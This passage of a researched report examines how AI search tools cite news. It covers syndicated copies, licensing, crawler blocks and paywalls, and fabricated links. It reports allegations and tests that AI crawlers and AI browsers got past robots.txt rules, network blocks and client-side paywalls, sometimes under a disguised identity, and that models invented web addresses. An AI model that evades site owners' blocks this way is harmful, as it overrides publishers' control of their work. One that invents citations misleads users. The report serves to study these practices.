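A canonical tag is a line in a page's code that gives the address of the preferred version. The *Courier* can ask the portal to add one to its reprint. Bing recommends this whenever the agreement with the partner allows it. Google used to recommend it too but now advises against it for syndicated articles, as Search Engine Land's *Google no longer recommends canonical tags for syndicated content* reported. Google explains that the pages are often very different in overall content, which is the problem in the third row of the table above. Gabe found that the tags helped some publishers but didn't always work.

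Google's preferred remedy is a `noindex` tag, an instruction to search engines to leave the page out of their indexes. It is firmer than a canonical tag because the search engine doesn't have to choose between two versions. Google can try to identify the original without a `noindex` tag, but "it's harder", according to a Google representative's post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Details SEO Guidance For Content Syndication Partners*.

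The version of the tag in Google's help page for news publishers applies to Googlebot, Google's own crawler. If the portal copies that line, its reprint can stay in the indexes of Bing and other companies, and an AI search tool that uses one of those indexes can still cite it. The *Courier* would need to ask for a tag that applies to every search engine.

The portal also has to agree, and GSQi, Gabe's consultancy, notes that most syndication partners want their copies to rank in search. Search Engine Journal reported 2023 data showing that Yahoo News got a high share of the search traffic for stories it had republished. A small newspaper may lack the bargaining power to make a national portal give up that traffic. Gabe still recommends `noindex` for both Google and AI search, though none of his published examples compares an article before and after a partner added the tag.

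The third option, which Microsoft also suggests, is to give partners an excerpt with a link to the full article. In the bus example, the portal might publish the first 100 words. The ninth paragraph, with the figure for rural routes, would then appear only on the *Courier*'s site, so the tool couldn't answer the user's question from the portal's page. This protects only the details the excerpt leaves out. If a user asks about Redline's higher fares, the first paragraph is probably enough, and the tool can still cite the portal.

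None of these measures works against a scraper. Both tags have to be on the copy, and whoever runs the copying site controls its code. Giving partners only an excerpt doesn't help either, because the scraper takes the full text from the *Courier*. Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* acknowledges that in "rare situations" the company's software may choose an unauthorized copy as the canonical page. It tells publishers to ask the site's host to take the copy down, or to ask Google to remove it from search results. The *Courier* has to find each copy first, and removing a copy from Google's results doesn't remove it from other companies' indexes.

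### Licensing deals

A publisher can also sign a licensing agreement with the AI company. As the Tow Center explained in Columbia Journalism Review, such agreements often give the company direct access to articles, so it doesn't need to crawl the website. This should help when an article is missing from the index, but it doesn't guarantee a correct citation, because the software still has to identify the licensed version as the original and rank it above any copies.

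The Tow Center found no consistent benefit from publishers' deals with AI companies in early 2025. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no URL for it. *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the researchers that its agreements were intended to produce accurate citations, but that the AI companies hadn't promised to be right every time.

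These comparisons are rough because they use only ten excerpts per publisher, with one attempt at each. *Time* may also have done well for reasons unrelated to its contracts, such as a prominent website.

More recent figures measure how often tools cite their partners, not whether the citations are correct. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that partner publishers received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, compared with 2.94% of news citations across all the tools studied. But it also counted 17 publisher partnerships for OpenAI and one for Google, so ChatGPT had many more partners to cite. BuzzStream warns against concluding that the deals caused the difference.

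### Tests of 2026 products

The tests of newer products that most resemble the Tow Center's used ordinary questions about the news instead of excerpts to identify, so they can't show whether error rates have changed since the Tow Center's test.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles over two weeks in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. They put the questions to six models with web search switched on, and four answered more than 90% correctly. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a smaller test without answer options.

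The models seldom cited the BBC, even though every question came from one of its articles. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the share of responses with a BBC link for each model:

| Model | Correct answers | Responses that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% |
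| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers think the differences reflect access at least as much as skill, because the BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that take its articles without permission. A tool that obeys the block has to find the facts elsewhere. The figures for Gemini may also be too low, because its citations were redirect links that the researchers couldn't follow automatically.

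A missing BBC link is also weaker evidence of misattribution than a wrong answer in the Tow Center's tests. Each excerpt in those tests had a single original publisher. Several news organizations may report the same event independently, however, and a tool that cites one of their reports for a fact in that report has made no mistake.

The larger risk is that the substitute contains different facts. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,497 wrong answers. They attributed 38.8% to a failure to find relevant material and 32.7% to a source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. One model found an English-language page with a range of 10–12% and answered 10%. A word-for-word copy of the BBC article would have given the right figure. All three classifying models agreed on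 only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A Canadian study came closer to the *Courier*'s situation. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, chose 140 articles from seven Canadian news organizations and asked the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about them, with web search on. When the question mentioned only the topic, the models named the original outlet in 1% to 16% of answers, although 29% to 69% of answers linked to some Canadian news site. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the rate rose to between 74% and 97%. The models can therefore credit a newspaper when given its name, but this result doesn't show that they can find the original unaided.

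Bridgman and Owen also tried a few questions in the chatbots the public uses. Claude found facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall, and credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free secondary source. Here a paywall may have had the same effect as a crawler block. In the main test, the models covered the distinctive reporting in paywalled articles almost as often as in free ones, 64% compared with 70%. The researchers think free versions on other sites explain most of the coverage of paywalled articles, but some models cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages from them.

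### AI-generated sources and rewritten copies

Mat Honan, the editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review*, told the Tow Center that he had seen AI tools cite rewritten versions of articles instead of the original reporting. Language models have made such rewrites almost free to produce. Rewrites are harder to detect than reprints because software that compares word sequences won't group them with the original, and the publisher can't find them by searching for an exact sentence.

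In *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit from May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimated how much machine-written text AI search tools cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different cited pages and extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 3,056 of those, or about 16%. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

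The true share may be higher. In a preliminary check, Pangram correctly cleared all 200 human-written texts. The researchers also tested it on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If AI wrote all of these articles, Pangram missed 31.4% of them. Readers can't rely on websites to disclose AI use either, since none of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers inspected did so.

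The audit provides only indirect evidence about rewritten copies. A program that detects AI-generated text analyzes how a page is written, which doesn't show where its facts came from. If the advertising site used a language model to rewrite the *Courier*'s article, its page would count toward the 16%, but so would a health charity's leaflet that staff drafted with AI from their own research. A word-for-word copy of a human-written article wouldn't count. Among the most cited sites, few citations went to news organizations, so the sample also isn't well suited to finding stolen journalism. To measure rewriting, researchers would have to search for an earlier article behind each flagged page and check whether the two share unusual details, such as a figure or an interview that only one newspaper had.

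Rewritten pages can also make one source look like several. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news and reading about a Google ranking update of September 2025 that never happened. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs, both apparently AI-generated. Ray's working theory is that one site's model generated the false story and other sites' software then rewrote it. If she is right, an AI search tool could find five differently worded pages about the update without finding any independent confirmation of it.

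## Planted pages, server logs and sites that block crawlers

A citation doesn't show which pages a tool's software opened. To learn more, investigators can plant a page whose text exists nowhere else and then ask an AI search tool about it. If the answer contains the planted text, the tool got it from that page, directly or indirectly. Investigators can also read a website's server logs, which record each page request, its time, and the name the requesting program gave. Most of this work concerns sites that try to keep AI companies out, and it shows that blocking can change which source a tool cites without keeping the site's content out of the answer.

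### What each barrier stops

The *Courier* can put up three kinds of barrier. The mildest is a robots.txt file, which contains a request for crawlers to stay away but can't block them. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) traces the practice to 1994. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt file doesn't breach the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) ban on getting around technical protections. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first such ruling in an AI copyright case.

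With a network block, the *Courier*'s server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, checks the requesting program's name and network address and doesn't send the article if they match a blocked crawler. Blocking by name works only if the program gives its real name. OpenAI tells site owners that robots.txt and network blocks are separate layers, and that its crawlers must be allowed by both.

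There are two types of paywall. With a server-side paywall, which the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg use, the site sends the full text only after checking the reader's subscription. With a client-side paywall, the site sends the whole article and covers it with a box asking the reader to subscribe, so software that reads the page's code can still read the full text.

None of these barriers affects text that already appears elsewhere, such as the portal's reprint or a sentence from the *Courier* that Google shows in its search results.

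### Index crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

OpenAI uses a crawler called OAI-SearchBot to collect pages for ChatGPT's search features. If a site blocks it, ChatGPT won't use the site in search answers but can still show it as a "navigational link". An answer may therefore link to the *Courier* without including any of its text. A separate program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages in response to users' actions, and OpenAI warns that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to it for that reason.

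OpenAI used to list ChatGPT-User among the programs governed by robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company removed that wording, and the marketing firm ICODA dates the change to December 2025. Perplexity takes a similar view of its own fetcher, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey the file.

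The argument for the exemption is that people can open any public page in a browser without consulting robots.txt, and the fetcher only does this for them. A publisher might reply that the person often sees a summary and never visits the page. The exemption probably helps with citations, at least, because a fetcher that opens the *Courier*'s article has the full text and the right address.

It helps less if the newspaper has also blocked the search crawler, because the article is then missing from that index and the tool may not find its address unless the user supplies it. Search Engine Journal points out that a site that blocks both programs loses visibility in ChatGPT's search in exchange for a control that OpenAI may not apply.

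It is becoming more common for sites to allow search crawlers but block AI agents. Cloudflare planned to make this the default from September 15, 2026, for pages with ads on newly added domains, and to block AI training crawlers there too. Under those settings, a tool can find the *Courier*'s article in an index but can't open the current version, so it may answer from stored text and link to a page that has since changed.

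### Four routes around a block

Blocked content can still reach an answer in several ways, and each has a different effect on the citation.

| Route | What the tool receives | How the citation comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A program opens the page without declaring who runs it | The article itself | Right, if the tool links to the page it read |
| A supplier copies search results and sells them | A title, an address and a snippet | Names the right source, but the tool never opened the page |
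| Another site carries a copy | All or most of the text | Names the wrong source, though the linked page supports the claim |
| Other outlets cover the same events | Different articles | Right for what those articles report, wrong if the answer presents it as the *Courier*'s work |

The undeclared fetch overrides the publisher's wishes but can give the user the best citation. Bought search results are more likely to cause errors, because a snippet can lose its context just as a chunk can. A tool that received only the headline and the sentence about rural routes would probably attribute Hartwell's cuts to Redline.

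### Cloudflare's unlisted domains

Cloudflare ran the best-documented test of an undeclared fetch. Some of its customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but complained that Perplexity could still access their content. Corral, Singhal and colleagues described their investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025).

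Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that could not be found by following links. It gave each one a robots.txt file telling all bots to stay out, and added network rules to block the crawlers Perplexity publicly identifies as its own. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, it answered with detailed information about their content.

Cloudflare's records suggested that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler requested the pages. This one identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare reported this pattern across tens of thousands of domains, with 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day and 20 to 25 million declared ones.

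This is strong evidence that Perplexity's content came from the test sites, because there was no copy or search result to take it from. The evidence that Perplexity itself sent the undeclared requests is somewhat weaker. Cloudflare identified the second program with machine learning and "network signals" that it didn't describe in detail. When a site that nobody else knows about gets a visit connected with a question to Perplexity, few explanations don't involve Perplexity, but the visitor could be a contractor. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) describes services that crawl pages for AI agents. Only Cloudflare's identification method links Perplexity to the millions of daily requests to ordinary websites.

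Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and it didn't report how many domains it set up or questions it asked. The test therefore shows that the route existed in August 2025, but not how often Perplexity's answers depended on it.

The result mixes two behaviors. Opening a page despite robots.txt fits Perplexity's stated position on fetches that a user requests, but that position doesn't cover a program that requests a page under a different identity after the site has refused the declared one.

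The researchers ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling. When they removed the instruction not to crawl from robots.txt and showed a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and they saw no follow-up visits from other programs. The test took place about four months before OpenAI changed its documentation, so the results may not describe ChatGPT's current behavior.

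When Cloudflare managed to block the undeclared program too, Perplexity turned to other sources, including other websites, and its answers became vaguer. In the bus story, an effective block may likewise send the user to the portal, while a block that lets the crawler through may leave the *Courier* correctly cited. The newspaper could still reasonably prefer the effective block, since it may care more about controlling its articles than about being cited.

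### Reddit's test post

Bought search results are harder to observe because the supplier visits Google, so the original publisher's logs have no record of the visit. Reddit tried to detect this route with a post that it compares to a marked banknote. It describes the test in its *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court on October 22, 2025, against Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Everything in the complaint is Reddit's allegation.

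Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, but not to Perplexity. In May 2024, Reddit demanded that Perplexity stop copying its data. Reddit alleges that Perplexity replied it would respect Reddit's robots.txt file, and that Perplexity's citations to Reddit then increased forty-fold.

To find out where the material came from, Reddit created a post that only Google's crawler could read. According to the complaint, Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or at least one other defendant must have copied it from Google's search results.

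If the post was visible only to Google, it's hard to see another source for the text. The conclusion also depends on Google not having passed the text on in some other way. The test can't identify which company copied the text, which is probably why Reddit wrote "and/or" in its accusation. The complaint describes only one such post and doesn't state how many questions Reddit asked or whether Perplexity's answers linked to the post.

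Reddit's other figures are less informative about Perplexity. Reddit subpoenaed data from Google and alleges that, between July 1 and July 13, 2025, the three suppliers made automated copies of search results pages containing Reddit material. The numbers in its table add up to about 3.1 billion pages, including 1.8 billion for SerpApi. But SerpApi has many customers, and the table doesn't show how many of those pages went to Perplexity. The forty-fold increase in citations is also limited as evidence, because citations can rise when a product gains users or changes its ranking.

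### Perplexity's replies

Perplexity responded publicly on the day of the lawsuit. PPC Land reported that the company said it had accessed Reddit's data lawfully and didn't train foundation models. "We summarize Reddit discussions, and we cite Reddit threads in answers", Perplexity said. It suggested that Reddit's real aim was to strengthen its position in licensing talks with Google and OpenAI.

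In court it made a different argument. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) covered a first motion in January, which argued that merely buying scraped data doesn't make a company liable. After Reddit amended its complaint, Perplexity (2026) asked the court in March to dismiss that version too. It argued that Reddit had never alleged that Perplexity itself scraped anything, and set out the alleged chain in five steps:

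1. Reddit's users write posts.
2. Reddit publishes them.
3. Google indexes them and shows excerpts in its results.
4. The other defendants copy the results.
5. Perplexity uses the copies in its answers, with citations to the original posts.

A motion to dismiss tests whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened, so Perplexity didn't have to tell the court whether Reddit's account of the chain was accurate. Perplexity argued that the chain wasn't illegal and that Reddit hadn't given enough detail to connect the company to the last step.

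The fifth step matters most to a reader of the answer. If Reddit's account is right, Perplexity linked to the correct threads but had obtained only excerpts of them. An excerpt may leave out a reply further down the thread that corrects it. A supplier's copy may also lack things that were on Google's page. Perplexity noted that in the amended complaint's only example, SerpApi's interface had missed the "Top answer" that Google displayed. If a user deletes a post after someone has copied the excerpt, the tool can still repeat it and link to a thread that no longer contains it.

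### The July 2026 rulings

Reddit's lawsuit and a similar one by Google both center on SearchGuard, a system Google launched in January 2025. When a search request comes from an unrecognized source, SearchGuard sends the browser a small test. A person's browser passes automatically, but most software that sends queries in bulk can't. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for allegedly getting past SearchGuard. Two federal judges reached different results within two weeks.

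PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reported that a judge in California dismissed all of Google's claims on July 20, 2026. The DMCA protects barriers around copyrighted works, and Google had described its results as a mixture of copyrighted and uncopyrighted material. The judge permanently dismissed the claims about results with no copyrighted content. She gave Google 21 days to try again on the rest, which concerned licensed images and similar items in the information boxes beside some results. For those claims, Google had failed to show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their work.

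Eleven days later, a judge in New York allowed most of Reddit's case to continue, as internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* reported. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the difference was that Reddit had described specific license terms requiring partners to protect its content, whereas Google had said little more than that it had licenses. The New York judge also rejected the argument that SearchGuard controls nothing because people can see the same results freely. He compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that lets in a house's residents but not other visitors.

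At this stage, the judge rejected Perplexity's argument that it was only a customer. He found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the queries using SerpApi's tool. He dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims and one of the DMCA claims against SerpApi, but left a conspiracy claim in place.

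| Question | Google's case | Reddit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the complaint adequately allege that SearchGuard is a barrier the DMCA protects? | No | Yes |
| Did it adequately allege that someone got around SearchGuard? | Yes, SerpApi | Yes, SerpApi and Perplexity |
| Has the court found that anyone actually did so? | No | No |

The point in the last row is easy to miss in news coverage. Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* states that the ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity or the scraping companies broke the law. The ruling lets Reddit's main claims proceed to discovery, where each side has to hand over evidence. Perplexity's records could then show what its model received on the day of the test post, which would be far better evidence than anything outsiders have collected so far.

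### AI browsers and blocked articles

In an AI browser, a model can open pages and carry out tasks for the user. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), published eight days after Reddit's lawsuit, describes an informal trial of two such browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet.

The researchers asked both browsers for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*, and both retrieved it. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity refused the same request, responding that the magazine had blocked their crawlers. The browsers succeeded because a website can't distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using Chrome, and because the magazine uses a client-side paywall. A citation to the magazine would have been correct, since the browsers had retrieved the article itself.

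Atlas seemed to avoid reading pages from publishers that were suing OpenAI, while Comet did not. When the researchers asked Atlas to summarize an article from *PCMag*, whose owner Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI, it assembled a summary from tweets about the article, syndicated versions, mentions in other outlets and related coverage.

Such a composite is difficult to cite correctly. A link to *PCMag* credits the right publisher, but for a page the browser hasn't read. Linking instead to a syndicated version or a tweet shows where the words came from but may leave the original reporters without credit. The summary can also include statements from other coverage of the same subject that were never in the article, and a reader can't check for this without access to the original.

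When asked about an article from the *New York Times*, which was also suing OpenAI, Atlas summarized reporting on the same topic from the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press instead of trying to reconstruct the article. Every page linked in an answer like that can support the sentence beside it, even though the user asked for one newspaper's reporting and received that of four other outlets. Whether that counts as misattribution depends on whether the answer makes the substitution clear.

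Three of the four outlets had licensing agreements with OpenAI. Atlas may favor OpenAI's partners, but one answer is too little evidence to tell, and a search would probably return all four anyway because they are large news organizations. The trial covered only a few articles, soon after Atlas came out, so it shows that these substitutions happen but not how often.

### TollBit's log data

Server logs can supply some of the missing numbers. TollBit, which analyzes bot traffic for publishers, reports how often AI bots request pages that robots.txt disallows. TollBit also sells a bot paywall and tools for controlling access to content, both listed on the page for its *State of the Bots* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt isn't enough.

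Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports TollBit's finding that 30% of all AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit robots.txt instructions. For ChatGPT-User, the figure was 42%. Automated traffic also shifted toward search between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, as crawling for AI training fell by about 15%, while fetching for AI answers rose by about 33% and crawling for AI search indexes rose by about 59%.

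The published figures for the first half of 2026 come mainly from Europe. According to Search Engine Journal, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. The earlier 30% figure covers scrapes by AI bots of all kinds, while the 15% figure covers only page-fetchers in one region, so the drop doesn't show that bots have become more likely to comply with robots.txt.

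All of these results depend on TollBit's definition of a bypass, which is any request to a disallowed page, whatever the operator's policy is. OpenAI could accept the count for ChatGPT-User and still deny breaking any rule, because it states in its documentation that the rule may not apply. The results also depend on how many sites disallow each bot. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other bot of its kind, so it has more opportunities to request a forbidden page. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

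The figures are probably too low in another respect. A server log records the name a program gives, so it doesn't show that an undeclared crawler is a crawler. TollBit acknowledges that publishers can't tell agents in AI browsers from ordinary visitors. Logs also don't record purchases of search results or visits to copies on other sites, so a newspaper could see no AI traffic and still find its reporting in AI answers.

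Server logs also don't show what the AI tool answered. The *Courier* can learn that ChatGPT-User opened its bus article at 9:14, but not whether the answer the user received mentioned the article or linked to the portal instead. To match a request to an answer, an investigator has to ask the tool the question and check the log for the same moment, as Cloudflare did with its test domains.

### Whether blocking costs a site its citations

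Publishers that want Google to index their pages for search but not use them for Gemini can block Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google says this keeps their content out of the training of future Gemini models and out of the sources Gemini uses for its answers. It also says the block doesn't affect a site's ranking in Google Search or the use of its pages in AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results.

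*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results for 11,500 queries in December 2025. The researchers collected the search results through SerpApi, which Google sued later that month. Their analysis of sources used the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned sources.

Gemini appears to respect the block completely. The researchers found 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC and Reuters, that Google Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited. All 21 block Google-Extended. So a user who asks Gemini about a story the BBC broke will get a link to another site, no matter how well Gemini can identify original reporting.

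AI Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even though Google says the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. For each query, the researchers listed every source that any of the three systems had returned and recorded which systems cited it. They then estimated how a site's characteristics changed its chances of being cited, controlling for the query, the site's popularity and its subject category.

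This doesn't prove that blocking caused the difference. Publishers that block Google-Extended may share other traits, such as paywalls, that make their pages less useful for a summary, and the analysis didn't account for paywalls. AI Overviews may also share some component with Gemini that takes the block into account. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and limited to a single point in time. A stronger test would follow the same sites before and after they changed their robots.txt files.

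The study also did not trace what replaced the missing publishers in AI Overviews. If the replacements were independent reporting, users lost little, but if they were reprints and rewrites, blocking would add to the misattribution that publishers complain about. To find out which it was, researchers would need to compare the text of the replacements with the articles they displaced.

### Invented concepts on open sites

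Planted pages can also show what happens when sites don't block crawlers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, researchers invented a concept, checked that AI search tools had no information about it, and published articles about it on nine public platforms in April 2026. Eight of the ten tools they tested cited the articles within a week.

A link alone did not show that a chatbot had used an article. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that the researchers could look for in the answers. Once Perplexity had begun to cite the articles, it linked to them in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of these details. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, linked to them in 30 of 35 answers and repeated details in 23. Perplexity may still have taken something more general from the pages.

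On the eleventh day, the researchers deleted everything they had posted. Doubao kept citing the articles about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the experiment. Anyone who followed those links would have found the pages gone and might well have assumed the model had made up the addresses.

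## Link checks and web addresses written from memory

A dead link in an AI answer may point to a page that has since disappeared, like the deleted articles that Doubao kept citing, or the model may have written an address that never worked. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by requesting every cited address and looking up the failures in a web archive. The share of dead links they find ranges from almost none to nearly one in five, depending partly on the tool, but also on which links they collected and what they counted as dead.

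### How a model composes an address

When a model writes an address from memory, some parts are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the *Courier*'s bus article is at `/2026/03/redline-raises-fares-48213` on the newspaper's website, and that address wasn't in the model's training data. The model will almost certainly get the domain right, because every *Courier* link has the same one. It can infer the year and month if it has information about roughly when the story ran, and it can predict the headline words from the subject. But it can't infer the last digits of the article number from anything it has learned.

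The chance of a correct address is the product of the chances for its parts, where each chance assumes that the earlier parts are right:

P(address) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The chances in this table are invented:

| Part of the address | Chance of getting it right | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Year | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Month | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "redline", "raises", "fares" | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.49 |
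| First two digits of the number | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Last three digits | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The model gets about one in 4,100 of the *Courier*'s addresses right, but it would get about half right if the addresses left out article numbers. The model can also get a long address wrong even when no single part is hard. If an address has twenty tokens and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole address right only 36% of the time.

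An early mistake can also cause errors in what the model writes next. In 2024 Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, asked ChatGPT for a link to a well-known 2019 investigation in *The Atlantic*. ChatGPT named the right magazine but dated the article to October 2014, and its link forwarded to an October 2014 story about the militant group Boko Haram.

Models get such details wrong for a statistical reason. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model trained to predict text well will still make errors on arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An article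 number is similar, because no pattern connects it to the story. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that answer, so guessing earns a higher score.

A model with a search tool can still write web addresses from memory, because it doesn't always search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts with web search available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of them and GPT-5.3 on only 140. Any address that GPT-5.3 wrote in its other 860 answers must have come from its training or from the prompt.

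### What models remember about their sources

Models can recall some addresses well. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the addresses of Wikipedia pages that would answer a question. With ten examples in the prompt, its first address led to a page containing the answer for 63% to 80% of questions, depending on the test set, compared with 51% to 61% for Google search restricted to Wikipedia. When the researchers asked for up to ten addresses per question, more than 68% were valid, though the share fell as the list got longer.

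Wikipedia addresses are among the easiest to write from memory, because each contains the page's title, and the prompt supplied the beginning. Results were much worse without a restriction to Wikipedia. *Trapping LLM Hallucinations Using Tagged Context Prompts* (2023) found that wrong addresses substantially outnumbered working ones for every model tested. The models did slightly better with titles and other references in words, probably because words are easier to predict than the arbitrary characters in many addresses.

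Researchers have also tried to train models to cite the documents they learned from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes adding an identifier to each training document and then teaching the model to cite that identifier. This worked when the researchers also added varied versions of the training text, a technique called data augmentation.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on real web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. It used titles as identifiers because models memorized them better than numbers. When the training only added the title to the end of each document, 2.4% of one model's citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. Adding practice questions that linked facts to titles and titles to facts raised this to 32.6%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 23%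 on questions based on Wikipedia and zero on questions based on scientific papers or general web pages.

Recognizing a document was much easier for the models than citing it. On a set of invented documents, the best-trained model named the right title 95% of the time when it saw the full text, but only 54% of the time when it had to find a source for its own answer. The software limited these models to titles in the collection, so they couldn't invent a source, but about two-thirds of their citations to scientific papers were still wrong.

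### Links to OpenAI's news partners in 2024

In June 2024, Nieman Lab asked ChatGPT to find many investigations, including the one dated to 2014. Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT made up addresses for at least ten publications that had licensing deals with OpenAI, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde*. ChatGPT almost always named the right publication, and the made-up addresses usually followed that site's format but had the wrong words or numbers.

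ChatGPT's guesses could be close to the real addresses. In its address for *The Atlantic*'s reporting on Books3, a collection of copyrighted books used to train AI, ChatGPT got the section, year and month right and ended with `books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324`. The address of one of the real articles ends with `books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`. ChatGPT's address redirected to a different technology story from the same month, probably because the website looks up articles by number.

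These articles had won prizes or been widely discussed, so their addresses had probably appeared many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent facts that appear repeatedly in that data, such as references to books and articles. Fame evidently wasn't enough for ChatGPT to reproduce an address exactly, and it would have been less likely to get a small newspaper's addresses right.

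When Nieman Lab tested ChatGPT, links in parentheses after a publication's name were much more accurate than links elsewhere in the answers. OpenAI declined to explain the difference, but software may have attached the links in parentheses while the model wrote the others. The company said it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised its partners. Nieman Lab didn't calculate an error rate, and the product it tested no longer exists.

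### Stale and nonexistent addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They counted an address as non-resolving if it returned an error or no response, and then looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the address was stale. If not, they concluded that it had probably never existed, and called it hallucinated:

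nonexistent = non-resolving − stale

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, along with answers other researchers had already collected from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analyzed ten of these systems. Their abstract gives 53,090 addresses for DRBench, but the ten systems' links add up to 23,269. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They put these questions to three newer models and collected 168,021 addresses.

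The rates for individual systems come from DRBench:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Nonexistent | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
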